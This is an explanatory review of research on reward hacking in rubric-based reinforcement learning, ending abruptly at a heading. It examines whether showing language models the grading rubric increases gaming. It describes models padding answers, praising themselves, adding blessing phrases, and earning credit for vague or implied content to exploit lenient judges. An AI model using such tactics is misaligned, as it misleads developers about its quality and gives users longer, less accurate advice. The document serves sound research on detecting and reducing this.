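# Does showing a model the grading rubric increase reward gaming?

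## How rubric rewards work, and who can see the rubric

A rubric is a list of written criteria for marking a piece of work, with points attached to each. AI developers now use rubrics to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In this method, called rubric-based reinforcement learning, one model answers a question, a second model marks the answer against the rubric, and the training software adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as increasingly the default recipe for open-ended tasks such as clinical advice and creative writing.

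In most of this work, the model never sees the rubric during training, but some developers have started to show it. They hope the model will learn what they want sooner. The risk is that it learns to raise its score without giving better answers. A clean test would train two copies of one model, identical except that one has the rubric in its prompt, and then ask people who have never read the rubric which copy gives better answers. Nobody appears to have published that test. The available evidence instead comes from experiments on related questions, and from older research on announced tests and on students who get the marking criteria in advance.

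### From a checklist to a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. It works most reliably where a program can check the result, for instance by running the code or comparing a number with the known answer. A program can't check the answer to a question about a sick child in this way. Developers used to handle such questions with a reward model, a network trained on many human choices between pairs of answers. Each choice reduces every aspect of quality to one preference label, as Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, while a rubric keeps the aspects separate.

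Take an invented case. A parent writes that their child has a fever and asks what to do. The rubric for this question has four criteria:

- +5 if the answer asks the child's age;
- +4 if it names danger signs that call for a doctor;
- +3 if it bases the medicine dose on the child's weight;
- −5 if it recommends aspirin, which doctors avoid giving to children because of its link with a rare, dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome.

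The model being trained is called the policy. The model that marks its answers is the judge. In the set-up of Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, the judge receives the conversation and the numbered criteria, and returns "true" or "false" for each one. With a negative criterion, "true" means that the answer committed the fault. The training software then computes the rubric reward:

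$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The numerator adds up the points won and lost, and the denominator is the most an answer can earn. An answer that asks the age, names the danger signs and avoids aspirin scores 9 out of 12, or 0.75.

That answer would still score 0.75 if it ran to two thousand words or got the normal range of body temperature wrong, because no criterion covers brevity or the accuracy of its other claims. Real rubrics are similarly lopsided. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted nearly 13,000 criteria from medical and science rubrics and found that about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while under 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something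 unwanted was absent. They argue that a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but can hardly list all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

### What one training step does

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The policy writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores each, and the software compares every score with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

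$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. The software makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it caps the size of each change. With four answers to the fever question, one step might look like this:

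| Sampled answer | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks age, names danger signs, doses by weight | 12 | 1.00 | +1.26 |
| Asks age, names danger signs | 9 | 0.75 | +0.63 |
| Doses by weight, nothing else | 3 | 0.25 | −0.63 |
| Asks age, then recommends aspirin | 0 | 0.00 | −1.26 |

Real training runs use bigger groups. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 answers per question, and the original mathematics work sampled 64.

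The advantage depends entirely on differences between the sampled answers in a group. If none of them asks the child's age, none earns the five points for asking, and the policy gets no signal that those points exist. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a cycle in which the model cannot learn what it cannot explore, and gives it as the reason for putting criteria in the prompt.

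Every word in an answer also gets the same advantage. If the top answer in the table also contains a false sentence about cold baths, the software reinforces that sentence along with the danger signs. Over thousands of steps, training can reinforce padding and errors that appear alongside whatever earns points. However, a policy that grows wordier is not necessarily exploiting its rubric. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a different update rule, cites work showing that standard GRPO has a bias of its own that can favour longer answers.

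Published formulas differ in how they handle negative criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues divide by the sum of the absolute values of all weights and award the points of a negative criterion to any answer that avoids the fault. Under their formula, the 0.75 answer scores 14/17, or 0.82, and a blank page earns 5/17 for not recommending aspirin. For any single question, though, the two formulas' scores differ only by a constant shift and scale, and the GRPO advantage cancels both. The same verdicts therefore produce the same policy update. Only the reported scores change, which is a reason not to compare them across papers.

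### Four arrangements

The most common arrangement is the **hidden rubric**, which only the judge sees. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a training setup in which the policy's prompt contains only the user's question and the judge receives the criteria separately. The policy can still learn about the rubric from its grades. Rezaei and colleagues calculate that a typical run, with five passes through the data and 16 answers each time, produces 80 graded answers per question. Each grade is one number with no explanation, but 80 of them give a good deal of information about what scores well, and policies do learn to game rubrics they have never seen.

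A **visible rubric** is included in the policy's own prompt. Zhou and colleagues show the policy different shares of the criteria for different sampled answers in a group, from all of them to none, and withdraw this help as training goes on. They call this scaffolding, after the teaching practice of supporting a learner and then stepping back. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, put the scoring rules for a logic puzzle in the prompt and keep them there throughout training. A program scores the answers instead of a judge, but the question of visibility is the same.

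In the **teacher-only** arrangement, a teacher model, either a second copy of the policy or a larger model, reads the rubric and the policy does not. The policy learns to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, a technique called distillation. The rubric is privileged information, available during training but not afterwards. Rezaei and colleagues use a frozen copy of the policy as teacher and train without a judge. Wang and colleagues use a larger model as teacher, then switch to ordinary rubric rewards with a judge.

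A **published rubric** is one that anyone can read. Gunjal and colleagues released rubrics for about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science, and some well-known medical benchmarks also publish their criteria. Developers can then train on the rubric directly, and its text can end up in later models' training data. Publication can overlap with any of the other arrangements. Wang and colleagues took 4,500 training questions from HealthBench, a public medical benchmark, so anyone could read the rubrics. The teacher saw them in one stage and the judge saw them in the next, but they never appeared in the policy's prompt.

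These labels describe what the model sees in training, which can differ from what it sees when tested or used. Zhang and colleagues showed the model their scoring rules throughout training, then reported results on the puzzles without them. For one measurement, Mahmoud and colleagues trained without the rubric, then put it in the trained policy's prompt to see how its answers changed. The difference matters in practice because users, such as a parent asking about a child's fever, will not supply a rubric. Scores earned with the criteria in the prompt mostly measure how well a model follows instructions, while scores earned after the criteria are removed measure the lasting effects of training, which can include bad habits.

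### What counts as gaming

Reward gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means raising the reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure, or while making that quality worse. Definitions vary slightly. *RubricArmor* (2026) adopts a strict one from earlier work, under which a rise in the imperfect reward counts as gaming only if it makes the true objective worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it as catering to the training judge's preferences, and detects it when that judge's scores diverge from those of a stronger judge marking the same answers.

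The choice of definition affects what an experiment can find. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the judge gave full marks to a physics answer that contained no derivation. The answer included claims that the derivation was complete, that the text was at least 7,000 words long and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". A stronger judge could catch that. Now suppose an answer to the fever question asks the age and names the danger signs, but buries them among thirty others, several of them wrong. Two careful judges using the same rubric would both give it 9 out of 12, so the gap between their scores would be zero. Only a rubric-free judgement, in which people or models who have not seen the rubric compare answers, would detect the damage. Both answers count as gaming under the broad definition.

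Following a stated criterion is not necessarily gaming. If the policy asks a child's age because the rubric lists that question, the parent still benefits, which is why the question is in the rubric. A rubric in the prompt works like any other instruction as long as higher scores come with better responses. Gaming occurs when the policy writes text to trigger a criterion without doing what the criterion was meant to check. Both good instruction-following and gaming would raise the rubric score after a model sees the rubric, so the increase is poor evidence for either.

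A visible rubric shows a model both what the developer wants and what the grader will count. In the scoring rules that Zhang and colleagues put in the prompt, a correct answer earns 2 points, a readable but wrong one loses 1.5, and an unreadable or unfinished one loses 2. These rules partly restate the task, but they also show that a stuck model does better to guess than to stop. In the fever rubric, the tactical information comes from what is left out, since a policy that can see all four criteria can also see that a wrong dose of some other medicine loses no points.

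Developers can show a model the rubric's criteria without revealing much about how they are scored, and existing prompts differ in how much they reveal. When Mahmoud and colleagues put a rubric in a prompt, they list the criteria without weights and tell the model to stay truthful if a criterion would require a falsehood. One of the teacher prompts in the study by Wang and colleagues includes the weights and tells the model to maximize the total score. Both sets of instructions ask the model not to mention the rubric. No one seems to have compared how much gaming these prompts lead to.

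### Generic and prompt-specific criteria

How much a visible rubric reveals depends on the kind of criteria it uses. Generic criteria apply to every question. Gunjal and colleagues tested a set of four, which ask for an answer that is free of factual errors, covers all the essential parts of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. These criteria contain no medical information that a model could use in its answer.

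Prompt-specific criteria are written for a single question and often contain part of its answer. One question in the same study asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive over four hours. The textbook formula yields 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends a cautious first dose of about 150. One of the most heavily weighted criteria requires the response to recommend "about 150 mEq", and another sets out the arithmetic leading to 780. Such rubrics reveal the solution because a language model writes them from a reference answer. For multiple-choice questions, the model is instructed to include a criterion that names the correct option.

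Prompt-specific criteria also trained models better than a generic set in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, who attributed the difference to generic criteria missing the requirements and common mistakes of particular questions. So developers have the most reason to use the rubrics that, when shown to a model, come closest to giving it an answer key. If a model's score rises when it sees such a rubric, it may have understood the task better, copied the key, or both.

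The fever rubric falls in between. "Asks the child's age" reveals little beyond the fact that age matters. If a model has not already learned about the danger of aspirin, the aspirin criterion supplies that medical knowledge, which a parent would want the model to have wherever it came from.

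## Gaming a rubric the model never sees

Policies also game rubrics they have never read, so any claim that showing the rubric makes gaming worse needs to be tested against the amount of gaming that occurs when the rubric is hidden. That baseline varies widely and depends mostly on how careful the judge is and what the rubric leaves out.

### What scores alone can teach

Training reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers have in common, whether or not it made them better.

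Suppose the judge of the fever question adds 0.5 to the reward of any answer that ends with a kind wish, and nobody has noticed. The policy writes four answers. Two ask the child's age and name the danger signs, and get a reward of 0.75 each. The other two only give a dose by weight, and get 0.25 each. If no answer ends with a kind wish, the good answers get an advantage of +1 and the poor ones −1. But if one of the poor answers ends with "I hope your little one feels better soon", its reward rises to 0.75 and its advantage to +0.58, the same as the two good answers. The software then reinforces the whole answer, including the kind wish.

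Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses of this kind in a judge to see whether a policy would find them. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the answer against its rubric, and the other adds 0.5 to the reward whenever it detects a particular feature unrelated to quality. The software records the two parts of the reward separately, so the researchers could see when the total kept climbing but the rubric score did not. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and its prompt did not mention the bonus.

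The experiments tested four features (particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part layout) on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Step at which gaming began | Benchmark score after training |
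|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No bonus | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | – | Not found | – |
| Medicine | No bonus | – | – | 47.4 |
| Medicine | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
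| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Medicine | Three-part layout | – | Not found | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers before gaming began. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in the successful ones. In both tasks, the higher the ratio, the sooner the policy found the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that ordinary training was already reinforcing features that tended to appear in good answers, which gave the policy more chances to collect the bonus. Six runs can't establish this, but the order held when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

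All six policies scored lower than the one trained without a bonus. The two that learned to praise themselves also scored lower than the untrained model, which got 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the medical one. A planted bonus is cleaner and probably larger than most real judges' biases, so CHERRL can't be used to estimate how often policies game an ordinary judge. But it shows that a policy can find a shortcut from its scores alone, even when no rubric mentions it.

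### Credit for things the answer did not do

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements for ordinary judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. Each subject had one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs differed only in subject and judge.

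Checking the grades required something better than the training judge, so the study used a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They come from different companies, which reduces the chance that one company's quirks decide the result. The panel played no part in training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. Many developers still choose weak judges because they cost much less to run.

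Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions per subject, and both the training judge and the panel marked the answers. The exploitation rate is the share of newly won credit that the panel rejects:

$$\text{ExploitationRate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}\,J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for question $i$. $N^{(t)}_{i,k}$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one. $J^{(t)}_{i,k}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the judge of the fever question starts to credit two criteria between checkpoints, the danger signs, worth 4 points, and the dose by weight, worth 3. If the panel unanimously rejects only the dose criterion, the exploitation rate is 3/7, or 43%.

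With the weak judge, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Reward from the training judge rose sharply throughout, while reward from the panel improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

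The measure is a share of new credit, so it can rise simply because the policy has run out of real improvements and more of what remains is noise in the judge's marking. A separate test makes that unlikely to explain the whole rise. On HealthBench, the public medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge went from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, so the later training steps did some damage. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of it. Mahmoud and colleagues also found roughly the same turning point with a measure that uses the policy's own word probabilities and no judge.

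The panel consists of models, so it could make the same mistakes as the judges it checks. To test this, the researchers compared it with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels per subject from medical and science experts. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages performance on the passes and the fails. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science on answers that had not been optimised against it. That small difference was enough to produce the gap in the training runs, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how reliable it will be as a reward.

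Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had a language model sort them by the judge's mistake. The types are easy to picture with the fever question:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The criterion asks for the danger signs and the age below which a fever is an emergency. The answer gives only the signs.
- **Implied content counted as stated (35%).** The criterion asks the answer to warn against aspirin. The answer recommends another medicine, and the judge infers the warning.
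- **Matching on the general topic (29%).** The criterion asks for a dose based on weight. The answer discusses doses for children.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types hardly changed between judges, between subjects or over training. This suggests that the mistakes come from the task of checking text against a short criterion, and that a better judge makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

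*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested the judges more directly. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for some criterion, deleting everything that satisfied the criterion and leaving the generic statements around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the judges still gave the credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The judges therefore responded to the missing content, but only a little. Incomplete deletions could explain some of the retained credit, but it would take a great many to explain figures this high.

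In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The policy said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met. A policy can earn credit on such a criterion without seeing it, because a vague remark about regional guidelines is enough. Fan and Yoon also re-scored recorded groups of training answers and found that removing a single unearned credit could turn an answer's advantage from positive to negative. In their training runs on HealthBench, reward rose under both judges while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell.

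### Worse answers from a judge that marks correctly

A better judge can still only grade on the criteria it is given. To test whether higher rubric scores meant better answers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but when they compared the same answers without it, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%.

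The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness from 4.6 to 5.6, but it lowered factual correctness from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8, and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. Overall quality fell by one point. Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The policy met 60% of the safety-disclaimer criteria after training, up from 26%, but it met no more of the criteria about what an answer should avoid.

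Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. As the policy met more of the criteria that reward including something, the number of false claims rose, but the proportion stayed about the same. A parent with a sick child is still worse off with three errors in thirty claims than with one error in ten.

Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges without the rubric to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Those instructions are reasonable for medicine, but they come close to describing the fault that training produced, and judges with vaguer instructions might have given higher scores. The gap was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell by only 0.24. HealthBench rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, compared with under 9% in the training rubrics. This fits the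 idea that missing penalties cause the damage, but the questions differ too, so the comparison doesn't settle it. Each result also comes from a single training run.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger drop. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the standard weighted sum and repeated every run three times. In both training and testing, the policy received the question but not the criteria. The researchers measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each question and is the figure most papers report. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, covering whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient and makes it clearly. The researchers did not use these physician criteria in training.

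Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, which on its own would look like successful training, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of that fall came within the first 50 of 300 training steps. Answers grew from 3,000 characters to 11,700. In a model twice the size, appropriateness also fell, from 62.5 to 29.5.

One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the reply not bury the advice to seek emergency care in wordy text.

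The researchers could see the incentive before any training took place. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and watched the reward change:

- Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100.
- Recommending an unnecessary, risky test raised it by 0.3.
- Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9.
- Rewording the answer without changing its meaning raised it by 1.1, which gives a sense of the noise.

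Under that reward, a policy does better to drop the key advice and mention one more item.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers. It agreed with individual physicians' verdicts on such criteria almost as well as physicians agree with one another, with a balanced F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.65 for physicians. DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured a 28-point drop in appropriateness, but a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a drop of only 8 points on the same answers. Developers who check for gaming with a judge from the same family as their training judge may therefore miss most of it.

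Results were less consistent when two judge models compared the trained and untrained models' answers blind, without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored the trained model's more complete answers despite their length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. In creative writing, both preferred the trained model almost every time. Hidden-rubric training doesn't always make answers worse, and the result depends partly on the judge's preferences even when the judge hasn't seen the rubric.

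Mahmoud and colleagues think the damage comes from what rubrics omit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of it to adding up points, because a policy that misses the one decision that matters can make up the loss with easy items. When the paper kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only if a whole group of related criteria held, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9. Limiting the length of answers left it at 27.1. Regrouping recovered about a third of the loss in medicine, but much less in science. Adding one fixed criterion to the ordinary rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness to 34.2. Both explanations seem partly right, and neither depends on whether the policy can read the rubric.

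### When training against a hidden rubric helped

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result on a different task, writing research plans. The researchers used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for judging plans for each goal. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, was given only the goal, and a frozen copy of the same model graded its plans against the criteria.

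Twenty-five machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the untrained model's twice. The average score was 7.9 out of 10 for the trained model and 7.3 for the untrained one. This is better evidence than most of the medical results because people with relevant expertise compared whole plans.

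Several choices probably helped limit gaming. Plans had grown much longer in early experiments, so Goel and colleagues subtracted a full point, the value of the whole rubric, from any plan over 750 words. The judge gave credit for a criterion only if that part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and wasting no effort. When they removed this check in a test with a smaller model, the share of criteria that a stronger judge accepted fell from 29.7% to 19.8%. They also stopped training early and kept the version from step 100. After about step 120, the model's score from the judge, a copy of itself, kept rising while its score from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, began to diverge.

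The trained plans still showed a milder form of the familiar problem. In 64% of comparisons, the experts found them less feasible than the untrained model's plans because they contained more unnecessary steps. The experts also found them slightly less clear to carry out. Outside machine learning, judge models asked for their overall preference disagreed with each other. On medical research goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model's plans 69% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred them 29% of the time.

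The rubric in this study was also partly visible to the policy. In an example that Goel and colleagues print, about half the criteria check constraints already stated in the research goal, such as that the method must be fully automatic. To earn those points, the policy had to do what the user had asked.

### What hiding the criteria prevents

Hiding the rubric does keep the policy from copying it. A policy that has never read "about 150 mEq" has to write that dose unprompted before training can reinforce it. The same protection against a shortcut appears in the two CHERRL runs where the policy never found the bonus. No blessing phrases spread during the instruction-following run, yet the same small model produced them in 98.7% of 300 trials when Wang, Hao and colleagues wrote the requirement into the prompt. It produced self-praise in 95% of trials when asked, but took more than 450 training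 steps to discover unaided that self-praise earned the bonus. The researchers suspect that the missing behaviours were too rare in those tasks for the policy to stumble on, and that longer training might have turned them up.

Hiding the rubric protects least against the most common kind of gaming. Chatbots already write long lists, disclaimers and loosely relevant facts, so training will have plenty of them to reinforce. Hiding the rubric also does nothing about a judge's blind spots, which aren't in the criteria. The policy finds them by being rewarded when it shouldn't be.

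*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares its ordinary policy, which never saw the criteria, with one trained using Zhou and colleagues' scaffolding method, which shows criteria early in training. Both policies were trained with the same weighted sum as the reward, and both ended with a coverage of 32.1. Appropriateness was 26.0 for the ordinary policy and 26.7 for the scaffolded policy, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. Their answers were almost equally long.

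The researchers included scaffolding as a competing method and did not set out to isolate the effect of showing the rubric. The two set-ups also arranged their training batches differently, and by the end the scaffolded policy no longer saw the criteria. Still, if seeing the rubric strongly increased gaming, some sign of that should have appeared here. Most of the damage came from a reward that both policies shared.

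## What a rubric in the prompt does before any training

The simplest way to study a visible rubric is to test a finished model without further training. Researchers ask the model the same questions twice, first without and then with each question's rubric in the prompt, and a judge scores both sets of answers. The rise in score is called the conditioning lift. The model's weights don't change, so the whole rise comes from adding the rubric to the prompt.

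### How large the lift is

Rezaei and colleagues measured the lift for four small open models on 4,000 medical and 4,000 science questions from RubricHub, a public collection with machine-written rubrics. Scores are percentages of the rubric's total weight. The two "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before answering. The last column divides the lift by the points the model missed without the rubric.

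| Model | Subject | Without rubric | With rubric | Lift | Share of missed points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Medicine | 27.0 | 71.0 | +44 | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Medicine | 33.0 | 78.0 | +45 | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Medicine | 43.6 | 89.8 | +46 | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | Medicine | 48.4 | 91.6 | +43 | 84% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Science | 31.0 | 62.0 | +31 | 45% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Science | 38.0 | 73.0 | +35 | 56% |
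| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Science | 47.1 | 82.5 | +35 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | Science | 51.5 | 83.6 | +32 | 66% |

In medicine, all four models gained about 45 points, although their starting scores were very different. The Thinking models started higher, so they gained a larger share of the remaining points.

The judge was GPT-5.4-mini, which grades more leniently than the full-size GPT-5.4, but leniency doesn't explain the higher scores. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a criterion as met only if all three models on their panel agreed. Under that rule, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's rubric score still rose from 0.25 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.30 to 0.65 on science questions when it was shown the rubric. When they trained the same model for hundreds of steps against a hidden rubric with the weak judge, the panel's score never passed 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science.

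### Where the extra points come from

Suppose an untrained model answers the fever question by naming the danger signs and suggesting aspirin. It wins 4 points, loses 5, and ends up with −1 out of 12. With the rubric in its prompt it scores the full 12. Those 13 extra points could have come from very different changes:

- **Asking the child's age (5 points).** The model already knew that a fever is more dangerous in a newborn than in a ten-year-old, and had simply left the question out. The criterion reminded it.
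- **Dropping the aspirin (5 points).** The model had never learned about Reye's syndrome and took the warning straight from the rubric. This parent is safer, but the next parent, whose prompt contains no rubric, will get the old advice.
- **Mentioning weight (3 points).** The model adds that "the right dose depends on your child's weight" and gives no dose. A careless judge marks the criterion as met, and the parent still doesn't know how much medicine to give.

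The judge receives only the finished answer, so all 13 points count equally. Of the three changes, only the sentence about weight is gaming.

Real rubrics contain plenty that a model could copy. One medical question in Rezaei and colleagues' paper asks which disease a long-term lack of vitamin B1 causes, and two of its criteria, each with a weight of 10, contain the answer, beriberi. A science question in the same paper asks why ortho-nitrophenol melts at a lower temperature than similar molecules. One of its criteria requires the term "chelate ring", which any model can copy. Another asks for the measured melting points of ortho-nitrophenol and a comparable compound, to within 5 °C, but doesn't state them, so a model has to know the numbers. Rezaei and colleagues don't report separate lifts for criteria a model can copy from and criteria it can't, so their results don't show how much of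 the total lift could be copying.

The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted by type allow a rough estimate of how much a model could gain by copying. Criteria that spell out a specific fact, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, carried 49% of the weight, but the untrained model earned only 21% of the points available for them. These criteria therefore account for more than half of all the points the model missed, and a model that reads the rubric can earn most of those points by restating it. This is a generous upper limit on copying, because the model may well have already learned many of the facts but left them out of its answers.

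It's also hard to guess from a question what its rubric will reward. *RubricRAG* (2026) had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for HealthBench questions and compared them with the physicians' own. The wording overlapped very little, and a judge model that compared their meaning found only moderate agreement. The comparison tests whether a model can predict what physicians will mark, and a model could know all the relevant medicine and still choose the wrong facts to include. Some of the lift probably comes from the rubric showing the model which true statements earn points.

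The Thinking models' reasoning traces show how they use the criteria. Rezaei and colleagues print the reasoning of Qwen3-4B on a question about thyrotoxic periodic paralysis, a muscle weakness linked to an overactive thyroid. The model goes through the rubric's 30 criteria by number and matches each to a medical point. Its reasoning includes reminders to use exact phrases such as "rebound hyperkalemia", which comes from one of the most heavily weighted criteria. The researchers also searched 4,000 medical reasoning traces from each Thinking model for words like "criterion", "rubric" or "checklist". These words appeared in 70% of the smaller model's traces and 73% of the larger model's, compared with less than 1% when the prompt had no rubric.

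These models write their answers to satisfy the rubric point by point. A careful doctor working from a checklist would do much the same, and the traces alone aren't enough to tell whether the patient gets a better answer.

### Judging the answers without the rubric

That requires a reader with their own reasons for preferring one answer to the other. The closest test uses a different kind of task. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for. In the hardest part, the user says that the job is done, and the model passes only if it adds something new that builds on an earlier detail. One user, for example, has finished the paperwork for an art installation and plans to load the car the next day. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the things needed first come out first, rather than just wishing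 the user luck.

Gemini 2.5 Pro replied to these closing messages both with and without the rubric as an instruction. Human raters preferred the reply written with the rubric in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 74% to 86%). They preferred it more than 70% of the time even when the original reply had already passed.

This is evidence that a visible rubric can improve an answer, but the effect depends heavily on the rubric. Each of the paper's rubrics states a single principle and says what would pass, earn partial credit or fail. Generic offers of help always fail, so padding gains nothing. A RubricHub rubric with 23 criteria, one of which demands at least four symptoms of each type of beriberi in separate bullet points, encourages a different sort of answer. The result is also weaker evidence if the raters saw the rubric, as raters did in the paper's other human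 study, because people who have just read a rubric are likely to favour the reply that follows it.

No one seems to have published a comparison like this for medical or scientific answers. It would take little extra work, because Rezaei and colleagues already have thousands of paired answers from the same untrained models and would need only judges who haven't read the rubrics.

Length might serve as a crude substitute, since answers grew much longer under hidden-rubric training, but the findings on length conflict. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found almost no link on HealthBench between an answer's length and its rubric score, with correlations no stronger than 0.08 for any method it compared. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training and found a correlation of 0.53 between length and the score on criteria that reward including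 something. Both results can be right, because if hard questions draw long answers and low scores, pooling all the questions can hide a link that holds within each one. Mahmoud and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared rubric scores with false claims. Neither figure comes from comparing one untrained model's answers with and without the rubric.

The evidence has the same gap for factual accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues counted false claims in the trained models' answers, but not in the rubric-guided answers that produced the 45-point lift. The rubric score can't replace that count. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether rubric scores can distinguish medical answers from versions of them that contain hallucinations (false or invented statements). On HealthBench, longer rubrics produced fewer tied scores, but the number of criteria had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well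 the scores distinguished the two versions. Adding criteria helped at first, then stopped helping.

### The self-internalization gap

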